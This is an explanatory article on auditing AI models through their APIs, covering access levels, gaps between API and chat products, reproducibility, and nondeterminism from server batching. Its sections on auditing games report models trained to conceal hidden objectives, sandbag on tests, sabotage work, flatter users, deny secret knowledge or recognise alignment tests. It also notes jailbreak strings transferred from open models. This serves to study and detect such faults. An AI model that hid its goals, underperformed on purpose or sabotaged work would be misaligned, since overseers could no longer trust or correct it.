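# Auditing AI models through their API: what outside testers can establish and how others can reproduce it

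## What an outside auditor can see through an API

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to write text. A customer's program sends a request over the internet to an application programming interface (API) and receives a reply. The company that runs the model is the provider, which may or may not be the developer that trained it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay on the provider's machines.

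Most outside auditors have the same access as an ordinary API customer. They write test questions, send them to the API, grade the replies and publish a finding. The finding is a claim about either one response (the model gave this dangerous answer on this date) or a rate (the model gives dangerous answers in 4% of cases).

A benchmark run applies a fixed set of questions to a model and reports a score, usually to compare the model with its rivals or its own earlier versions. An audit can use the same questions, but it tests a particular claim so that people who took no part in the testing, such as a regulator or a hospital choosing a chatbot, can rely on the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments in much the same way, as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. Besides a score, an auditor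 should also report what the claim covers, what exactly received the questions, and enough of a record for a skeptic to check the result. It is hard to establish from outside what exactly received the questions, because a good deal of software sits between the auditor and the model.

### The path of one request

A request is a short structured message. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's APIs, says that a request can include the name of a model, the messages for it to answer, and many optional settings, including a cap on length, the amount of reasoning and any tools (such as web search) that the model may call. One of the messages can be a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's words, for example to answer only questions about train tickets. In a bare API call, the auditor writes the system prompt or leaves it out.

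An auditor needs to know whether a model's name refers to a snapshot, a dated version that the provider keeps fixed, or is an alias, which the provider can point at a new version. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* lists gpt-5.6 as an alias that routes requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, one member of a family of models.

When a request arrives, the provider's software checks it and may screen it with an input filter, a classifier that looks for forbidden content. Requests that pass go to the model, which reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The serving software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply ends.

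Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.93, "Sydney" 0.05 and everything else the remaining 0.02. Out of 100 identical requests about five will then name Sydney, and in those five the rest of the reply will follow on from Sydney. An auditor who sends the request once will most likely see Canberra and know nothing of the five. (A setting called temperature controls how far the drawing strays from the most probable token.)

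Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers may never see it. Claude Opus 5 returns empty reasoning blocks by default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, and customers who ask for readable reasoning get a summary.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three ways in which a request to Claude can go unanswered. Input checks can reject the request, which produces an error code. An output classifier can cut off the reply while it is still arriving, in which case the reply carries the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy category such as cyber. The model can also decline in ordinary sentences. A reply cut off by the classifier still arrives with the code for a successful request, and a batch job lists it as succeeded, so an auditor who counts only errors will miss it. If the classifier stopped 30 out of 100 replies, those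 30 results measure the classifier, and outside testers don't know how the model would have finished the replies.

The API returns metadata along with the text. OpenAI's includes an identifier, a timestamp, the model's name, the reason the reply ended and counts of tokens, including reasoning tokens. For some models, a customer can also request log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities described above, for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position.

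All of this is reported by the provider, and the auditor's own log of requests is no more reliable as a record of what happened. OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting, although the request still succeeds. A log entry showing temperature 0 would therefore prove only that the auditor requested it. Some of the provider's systems also leave no trace in the reply. OpenAI's *Model guidance* mentions systems that monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment (roughly, behaviour that its developers did not intend) separately from the exchange with the customer.

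### The model and the product built on it

ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-5.4 is a model that has run inside it. Besides the model, the product includes the provider's hidden system prompt, the user's history and stored memories, filters, tools, and the software that routes each question to one model or another. An audit of a bare endpoint, the address where an API accepts requests for a given model, leaves out most of these other parts.

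In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to the closest matching API models. They ran each prompt five times on each between March and May 2026, and sent the two requests in each pair within seconds of each other. They switched off memory and, where the product allowed it, tools. Across nine benchmarks, the API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate.

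An auditor who looked only at that average would miss the cases they care about most. One of the benchmarks tests for sycophancy by giving the model two versions of a personal dispute, with the moral roles reversed in the second. The score depends on how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% through the chat product.

Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap by making the API imitate the product. They added system prompts that have circulated publicly for five of the systems, and the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing temperature and a related sampling setting made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the reasoning budget did so in only one test. The remaining gap could come from hidden routing, the serving infrastructure or a different version of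 the model behind the same name. Wang and colleagues could not rule out a different version, so they can't say why scores fail to transfer between the API and the product.

An auditor also can't apply a standard correction for the gap between the API and the chat interface, because its direction varies by model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which a second model played a user sliding into mania or conspiracy theories, and research assistants scored ChatGPT's side. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, reinforcement of a delusion) through the API as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 showed somewhat more in the chat interface. OpenAI's documentation presented those API endpoints as the way to evaluate the chat models. With only 14 conversations per condition, the small GPT-5 difference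 deserves less weight than the large GPT-4o one.

Other studies also found differences between the API and consumer products, in both directions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 and 35.7. On psychological questionnaires, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found lower hostility through the API across seven models, although one might expect consumer products to have stricter safety restrictions.

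An API finding about which medical tests a model suggests may hold fairly well for the product, but one about how the model engages the user probably will not. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and to the API. With GPT-5.3, 98% of ChatGPT's responses invited the user to continue, by asking for details or offering more, compared with 71% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% for ChatGPT and 99% for the API. The clinical content differed much less. The diagnoses, tests and referrals that responses mentioned overlapped almost as much between API and product as between repeated runs of either one. ChatGPT Health, a mode for personal health questions that can draw on the user's medical records, exists only inside ChatGPT, so auditors cannot test it through the API.

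An API audit is still useful, because many businesses build their own software on the API and are buying the endpoint itself. But auditors have to name the endpoint in their findings, and they have to test ChatGPT itself before making claims about it.

### Degrees of access

Auditors classify access by how much of a model's inner workings they can observe. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets them observe the whole model, including its weights and all its internal activity.

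*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds a broader scale on these categories. The scale is meant for tests that invited experts run before a model's release to find out whether it could help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. These experts need information and time as well as the model, so each of the three access levels combines model access, information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

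| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries; raw reasoning traces; versions from earlier in training or without refusal training; a switch for the safety filters | Log-probabilities; fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of sampling algorithm; the filters' responses | Full view of activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom training objective; direct access to the filters |
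| Information | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions; topics in the training data; the developer's assertions about its own tests; safety measures and their performance | Sampling settings and tool configurations in use; detailed methods of the developer's tests | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

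Activations are the values that pass through the network as it processes text, and gradients show how a small change to each weight would alter the result. AL2 includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, because it can draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. AL2 also includes log-probabilities. In the example of Australia's capital, a black-box auditor needs hundreds of requests to estimate the 5% chance of "Sydney", while an auditor with log-probabilities can read it from a single reply. Raw reasoning traces are in AL1 because they count as model output.

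A paying customer of a public API fits none of the columns. They can get log-probabilities from some models, which belongs to AL2, but they may not get raw reasoning and can't get versions without refusal training, both of which belong to AL1. Charnock and colleagues place testing of only the commercial version below AL1. Safeguards in the product can hide what the model can do, rate limits can keep samples too small, and any danger the evaluator finds is already in a released product. These are serious objections to an audit of the worst a model could do, but they matter less when the audit is about how the released endpoint behaves toward its users, because the safeguards are then part of what is being tested.

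The scale is a proposal, matched to one reading of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and practice has fallen short of it. Outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Invited testers get more access than customers in some respects. OpenAI has given some of them early versions and models with fewer safeguards, and has let them see the models' reasoning directly. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

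### Regrade, rerun and replicate

"Reproducing" an audit can mean three different things. Suppose an auditor writes 60 test cases, or items, and sends each one to a model five times (five repeats per item). A pharmacist acts as the grader, marking all 300 responses and finding unsafe drug doses in 18 of them. The failure rate, the share of responses that show the behaviour being tested, is 6%.

Regrading means scoring the 300 stored responses again. It doesn't require access to the model, so it can be done even after the provider has withdrawn the model. If a second pharmacist also finds about 18 unsafe doses, that supports the original grading. Regrading cannot show that the stored responses are genuine, or that the model still produces similar ones.

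Rerunning the audit means sending the same 60 items to the same endpoint with the same settings. A new rate near 6% confirms that the endpoint still behaves as the auditor reported. A rate of 3% could be due to chance, a change to the model, or a mistake in the original audit, and the tester can't tell which from the rerun alone.

Replicating a result means testing the same claim with new items that use different drugs, patients and wording. If the new results agree with the original ones, they support the general claim that the model gives unsafe doses, whereas rerunning the original 60 questions could only support a claim about those questions. If the results disagree, the original items may have been unusual, or the new ones may have been easier.

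The study by Kirgis and colleagues includes a regrade and something close to a rerun. For the regrade, two research assistants and GPT-5 scored the same conversations. The research assistants agreed with each other only moderately on individual behaviours (a correlation of 0.41), but the main results were the same whichever grader's scores were used.

In mid-August 2025 an existing benchmark, Spiral-Bench, put 14 opening prompts to the GPT-5 endpoint, and harmful behaviours outweighed protective ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, by about ten to one. The rerun in early October used the same prompts and endpoint, and protective behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a similar factor. A model wrote the user's later turns, so the rerun repeated the opening prompts and the procedure but not the exact conversations. A difference in procedure would probably have changed the results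 for GPT-4o's endpoint too, but those stayed roughly the same over those weeks. By October the August finding no longer described the GPT-5 endpoint, but the October run does not refute it, and a new grader can still score the stored August conversations.

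## What querying alone can and cannot establish

If the pharmacist had found one unsafe dose among the 300 responses instead of 18, that one would still show that the endpoint can give an unsafe dose, however many safe answers followed. If she had found none, the auditor would know that the model answered each of the 60 questions safely all five times, but not whether it would answer another question safely.

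*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) states that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the auditor adds assumptions. Auditors often have assumptions they can defend. If they draw their questions at random from a defined population, such as last year's calls to a hospital's drug information line, and the model stays the same during the test, responses with no failures put an upper limit on the failure rate for questions of that kind. The limit doesn't apply to anything else, so a model that gave unsafe doses only in Welsh, or only after forty turns of conversation, would pass the test.

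An auditor also can't tell from a single bad response how often the failure happens or what causes it. But many audits are useful without providing a guarantee or identifying a cause.

### Audits of commercial face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is one of the best-known black-box audits of commercial APIs. In the spring of 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three classifiers, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that took a photograph of a face and returned the label "female" or "male". The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on the existing benchmarks and didn't mention the training data.

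In the two existing collections of test photographs that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so they built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six standard skin types, which the auditors split into a lighter group of three and a darker group of three. The error rates were as follows.

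| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company could have quoted the top row and called its product ready for the market. Image quality might have explained the differences in the other rows, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied widely. The pattern held there, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

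By choosing inputs carefully, the testers could weaken a rival explanation without seeing inside the classifiers, but they couldn't establish the cause. Skin colour might have caused the errors, or darker skin might go along with face shapes and styles of dress that were rare in the training photographs. The testers couldn't check how rare these were because only the companies had the training data.

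All three companies released new versions within about seven months. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the portraits through the APIs again (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's classifier misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made a mistake on lighter-skinned men.

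The re-audit established that three endpoints had changed, and by how much on this test. It is less certain that they had improved on faces in general. Nobody had given the companies the portraits, but the first paper contained enough detail to rebuild the set, so a company could have tuned its classifier to it. Testing the endpoints on new portraits would have settled the question. It's also hard to say how much of the improvement the first audit caused. IBM and Microsoft both referred to that audit when they announced their updates, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no record of how fast a company the audit hadn't named was improving.

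An audit has to report its scoring rule because the error rate can depend on it. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the results its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted the label with the highest confidence score, which is what a customer would get by default.

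### Five limitations and an auditor's reply

Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone isn't enough for a rigorous audit, and they list five limitations. Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits of algorithms, read the paper hoping to learn what she could do with more access. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe, she calls all five points wrong. For three of them, though, she accepts the limitation but denies that it's a defect.

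Auditors can't try every prompt, so they use judgement to decide which ones matter. Tests built this way have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that someone plants during training). O'Neil replies that she uses historical data instead of inventing inputs. She gets the data from the company or with a regulator's help, and looks at how the system treated actual people.

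That's a strong answer for her clients, but someone with only an API key can't use it. They have no logs, so they have to make up the questions, which is the position Casper and colleagues describe. Even logs wouldn't show a trigger that nobody has used yet.

An auditor who can only query a system can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, or check whether the test questions were in the training data. O'Neil agrees, and says that audits are for deciding whether something is going wrong. An audit that shows a health algorithm treats Black patients badly has served that purpose, and the people who repair the system can find the cause.

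An auditor can correctly attribute filtered replies to the endpoint, since the endpoint includes the filter. If her claim is about the model, she may mistake the filter's effects for the model's behavior, unless the API labels filtered replies, as Claude's does.

**Misleading results.** Casper and colleagues worry that the auditor's choice of questions can bias the result, that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and that a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it. O'Neil says she doesn't care about biased reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a whole battery of discrimination tests. That standard depends heavily on consistency, because a system with a bad rule inside may pass every test until a different sort of applicant turns up. She doesn't discuss developers who train the model to pass the test,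 which may be the most serious of these worries for an auditor who publishes their questions.

**Unreliable explanations.** An auditor can change one part of an input and watch the output, but this often fails to identify the real cause. A language model's explanations of its own answers also tend not to match how it reached them. O'Neil accepts these limits and thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense anyway, so auditors should test for harm instead. Casper and colleagues argue that explanations still matter legally, because a person harmed by an automated decision may have a right to one in some jurisdictions, including the European Union, and someone then has to check whether it's accurate.

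Querying does little to help developers repair a model. It gives them examples of bad outputs to train on, but that training may leave the underlying fault in place. O'Neil says repairs are an engineer's job. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only fixable ones.

The two sides disagree mostly because they have different audits in mind. O'Neil is thinking of a system already making decisions about people, where the auditor knows which outcomes and groups to look at. That kind of audit can succeed without access to the system's internals. Casper and colleagues are thinking of a general-purpose model, perhaps not yet released, and want to know the worst it could do. O'Neil's reply doesn't help much there, because there may be no record of harm to examine.

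Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor with API access can collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with the weights can also train a small classifier to distinguish conservative from liberal users based on the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference, which it would need to do in order to pander. Conversations without pandering can't provide this kind of evidence, however many the auditor collects. The classifier's failure still isn't proof, since a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are imperfect and that nobody has thoroughly analyzed how a large model works.

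An API auditor can get some of the benefit of white-box methods by using open models. For several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, researchers optimised strings of text using the internals of open models, then sent those strings to the closed ones. The strings look like gibberish to a human reader, so an auditor who tries only ordinary sentences would be very unlikely to find one.

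### Auditing games

Researchers can test how much a tester's access matters by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing which testers find it. In an auditing game, one team trains the model and another investigates it without knowing what the first team did.

Much of this work began with a game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its own training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

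The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so this result isn't clear evidence for white-box access. The training data included documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit, so a team could find the answer by searching the data without learning much from the weights. Even an auditor who obtained a commercial model's training data couldn't count on finding the problem described there. There was also only one API team, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others.

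In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent, running it many times from the same starting point. The agent had chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. It solved the game in 13% of runs, and in 42% when a second layer of software pooled the findings of many runs. Interpretability and the data search were both key to solving it, so access to the weights seems to have helped beyond access to the data. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the result may not carry over to other models.

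Even investigators with deep access to the models did poorly in a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might raise suspicion. The investigators first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. They classified one of the five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly.

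Black-box methods couldn't reliably distinguish a model that was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) from one that was weaker. Methods that read the models' activations did better, but the models' odd habits caused false alarms. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Auditors looking for hidden ability therefore have good reason to ask for permission to fine-tune. The team that prepared the models was trying to defeat the investigators, so the results are more informative about dishonest developers than about sandbagging that arises by accident in training.

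Querying can work very well when nobody has trained the model to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of an internal Claude model and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A human researcher then reviewed the results for up to two hours and classified all five models correctly.

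The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the evidence against the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores. It was not apparent in the averages because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. One bad response can be stronger evidence than many clean ones, so a transcript of a model wrecking a safety monitor matters even if the average looks normal. An outside auditor might have found the saboteurs harder to identify, because at least one of the incriminating transcripts included the model's reasoning, which mentioned its "hidden goal", and API customers may never see that text.

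### Which tools find a hidden behaviour

Each of these games used a few models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench* so that they could compare tools on the same targets. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each version. One version flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another makes up citations about AI safety.

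Half of the models learned the behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to admit to it, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for the rest. Before this training, the document-trained models had confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones to about 9%, according to the team's summary on Anthropic's blog. The stronger method reduced both rates to 2% or less.

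The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. Three of the tools are unusual ways to get text out of the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply and lets the target continue. With user-turn sampling, the target writes the user's next message. With text completion, the target continues a passage that isn't formatted as a chat. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a second model wrote a varied batch of inputs and returned all the results to the agent.

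The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester that holds many conversations | 30.9% |
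| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training.

The tools' results differed widely for one model, which was skeptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to particular laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, surfaced features about AI governance, and the agent then succeeded in 8 runs. With scaffolded prefilling or text completion, it succeeded in 15.

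The other behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found this through chat, since it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model kept producing users who said they worked there. The agent then posed as staff from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs against the models with the milder training.

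The gains from black-box methods came mostly from the document-trained models, so these methods may not have a general advantage. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on those models, probably because it led them to repeat the kind of text they had learned from. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and most did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods most closely resembles how a real model might acquire a hidden behaviour.

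The agent also limited how much the tools helped. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it steered models toward honesty, they falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent followed these false leads. A stronger agent or a skilled person might learn more from the models' internals. The scoring was also more generous than a real audit could be, since the agent could make nine wrong guesses alongside a correct one without penalty.

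*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on a narrower task. The researchers trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another followed an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, but wouldn't reveal what the instruction said. A third answered questions as if it knew whether the user was a man or a woman. A smaller model acted as the auditor and had to guess each secret, given its type.

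When the auditor asked directly, prefilling and user-turn sampling raised its success rate above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools also beat the plain transcript in those two settings, but by a smaller margin. No method worked well on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues think the white-box tools were less effective on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret internally, so the activations often don't contain it. On ordinary questions, where the model had to use the hidden information to answer, the same tools helped in most settings.

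In an earlier draft of the study, the white-box tools looked much stronger on the secret word. The training sets for two of the three kinds of model were so narrow that the models' activations always leaned toward the secret. When Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten unrelated examples for every relevant one, the advantage disappeared. Sheshadri and colleagues are similarly concerned that narrow training may leave traces in their own models that are easier to find than those of a flaw that emerged gradually. The success rates for every tool may therefore overstate how well it would work on commercial models.

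The most important caution for an API auditor is that "black-box" methods may need more than ordinary API access. Both studies use the term for any method that only puts text in and takes text out, including making the model write the user's side of the conversation. A provider whose servers format every request as a chat can prevent this, and may not allow prefilling either. The 35.5% for plain chat is therefore the *AuditBench* figure that best matches ordinary API access. Any customer can also run automated tests with many conversations, but their value depends on the scenarios. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage. With Petri's results, the agent more often caught a model that agreed with users' mistakes (41 runs out of 64, against 17 with chat alone), but less often caught one that cared strongly about animal welfare (37 against 60).

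Better tools and more queries would still leave two problems. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can plant a behaviour in it that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the evaluation organisation Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly, 52% of samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the control condition. The model still answered correctly, and Apollo found those signs in its reasoning, so an auditor who saw only the answers would have missed them.

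### Which audit questions querying can answer

| Question | Can querying answer it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Can this endpoint produce a particular harmful response? | Yes, if it does so once | A full record of the request and the reply |
| How often does it fail on a defined kind of question? | Yes | Enough items and repeats, and a reliable grader |
| Does it fail more often for one group of people than for another? | Yes | Items that differ in the group and as little else as possible |
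| Has its performance on a fixed test changed since the last audit? | Yes | The same items, settings and scoring; the cause may stay unknown |
| Did the model or a filter block the reply? | Sometimes | Whether the API labels replies that a filter stopped |
| Is the model behind the name the one that the provider advertises? | Sometimes | How much the models differ in their replies |
| Does the model have a harmful behaviour that nobody has described yet? | Sometimes | The variety of the prompts, and whether training has taught the model to hide it; finding nothing is weak evidence |
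| Is the model performing below its real ability? | Rarely | Usually needs fine-tuning, and even that causes false alarms |
| Why does the model fail? | Rarely | Careful choice of items can weaken some explanations; the rest needs internals or training data |
| Is the model incapable of a given behaviour? | No | Access to the internals adds evidence, but no current method proves it for a large model |

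## Why identical requests return different answers

When a model names Sydney in five of 100 replies about Australia's capital, random sampling is the likely cause. Computers generate random draws with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. An auditor could therefore publish a seed with each request so that others could repeat the draws. She could also set the temperature to 0, which makes the serving software always take the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

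Neither method guarantees the same text twice from a hosted model, because the probabilities themselves vary slightly between identical requests. This variation comes from how servers do arithmetic, and a seed has no effect on it. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.930, and the software selects it whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.930. If the number is 0.9304, the software selects "Sydney" instead. If the same request an hour later gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.931, the same random number selects "Canberra".

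Engineers use the term nondeterminism for output that varies when the request and all its settings stay the same. Setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed does not always prevent it, although many people assumed for years that it would. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes a large 2024 study in which Atil and colleagues tested such settings and still got different outputs from repeated runs.

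### How rounding changes a reply

A computer stores each number in a model with a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. A computer that kept only three significant digits would add 4 to 1000, get 1004, and round it to 1000. Adding another 4 would give 1000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1000 plus 8 is 1008, which it would round to 1010.

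Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds long lists of numbers of very different sizes, many times for each token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. It got 102 different answers, all within a quadrillionth of zero.

A server can add the same numbers in a different order each time, even though a language model can compute the next token without the graphics processor (GPU) operations that depend on which core finishes first. A popular explanation for the changing order is that a GPU's cores calculate at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one GPU, and got exactly the same result every time.

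The main cause is batching, in which a server processes many customers' requests together. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole list by itself. When it's small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each list among several cores and combines their partial sums at the end. In the three-digit example, one core that adds 1000, 4 and 4 in turn gets 1000. If one core holds the 1000 and another adds the two 4s, the combined total is 1010.

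A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Other customers' requests affect how the software groups the additions, even though their text isn't added to the auditor's prompt. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server is deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests always produces the same outputs, but an auditor can't use this because she controls only her own requests. The problem affects ordinary processors and TPUs, Google's AI chips, as well as GPUs.

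Servers may also process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored work from an earlier request that began with the same words. Either can change the order in which numbers are added. If an auditor sends the same item five times in a row, the server might therefore do a slightly different calculation the second time, even if nobody else is using it.

### Near-ties between tokens

These errors usually make no difference, because one token is usually far ahead of the rest. The model gives every candidate token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. With only two candidates, the probability of the first is

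p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the first score minus the second. A small error in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times the error. If the two candidates are tied at 0.5, an error of 0.1 moves the first one to 0.525. If the first is already at 0.99, the same error moves it only to 0.991.

Fu and colleagues measured how much the probabilities vary. They ran four open models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters each, on three kinds of Nvidia GPU and one from Huawei. They asked each model ten exam questions 50 times, in batches with other randomly chosen questions. They then compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position, up to the point where any run's text diverged from the others.

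About 90% of those probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. These figures understate the variation that affects the output, because most of the ten candidates at any position have almost no chance of being selected. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where more than one token could plausibly be selected.

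Results were similar across the four models and four GPUs, and across versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger batches produced more variation. Fu and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because each model ran on a single GPU. Spreading a model over several GPUs, as providers do with their largest models, probably adds sources of variation.

At temperature 0, rounding differences can change the chosen token only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Once one token differs, the probabilities for the rest of the reply can differ by much more than a rounding error.

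Thinking Machines Lab's main experiment shows how this adds up over a long reply. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The replies included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they gave Feynman's place of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight replies can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72 different texts.

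Longer replies contain more near-ties. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of flipping, about 10% of 100-token replies and 63% of 1,000-token replies would contain at least one flip. Reasoning models may write thousands of hidden tokens before they answer, so two replies can diverge before the first visible word. AI agents work through many steps, which gives them even more chances to diverge.

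Replies can differ in wording and still give the same result. Queens is part of New York City, so all 1,000 replies agreed about where Feynman was born. An auditor comparing the texts word for word would count 80 outcomes, but a grader checking only the birthplace would count one. In other replies, the near-tie might be between "take" and "avoid", which could change the grader's verdict too.

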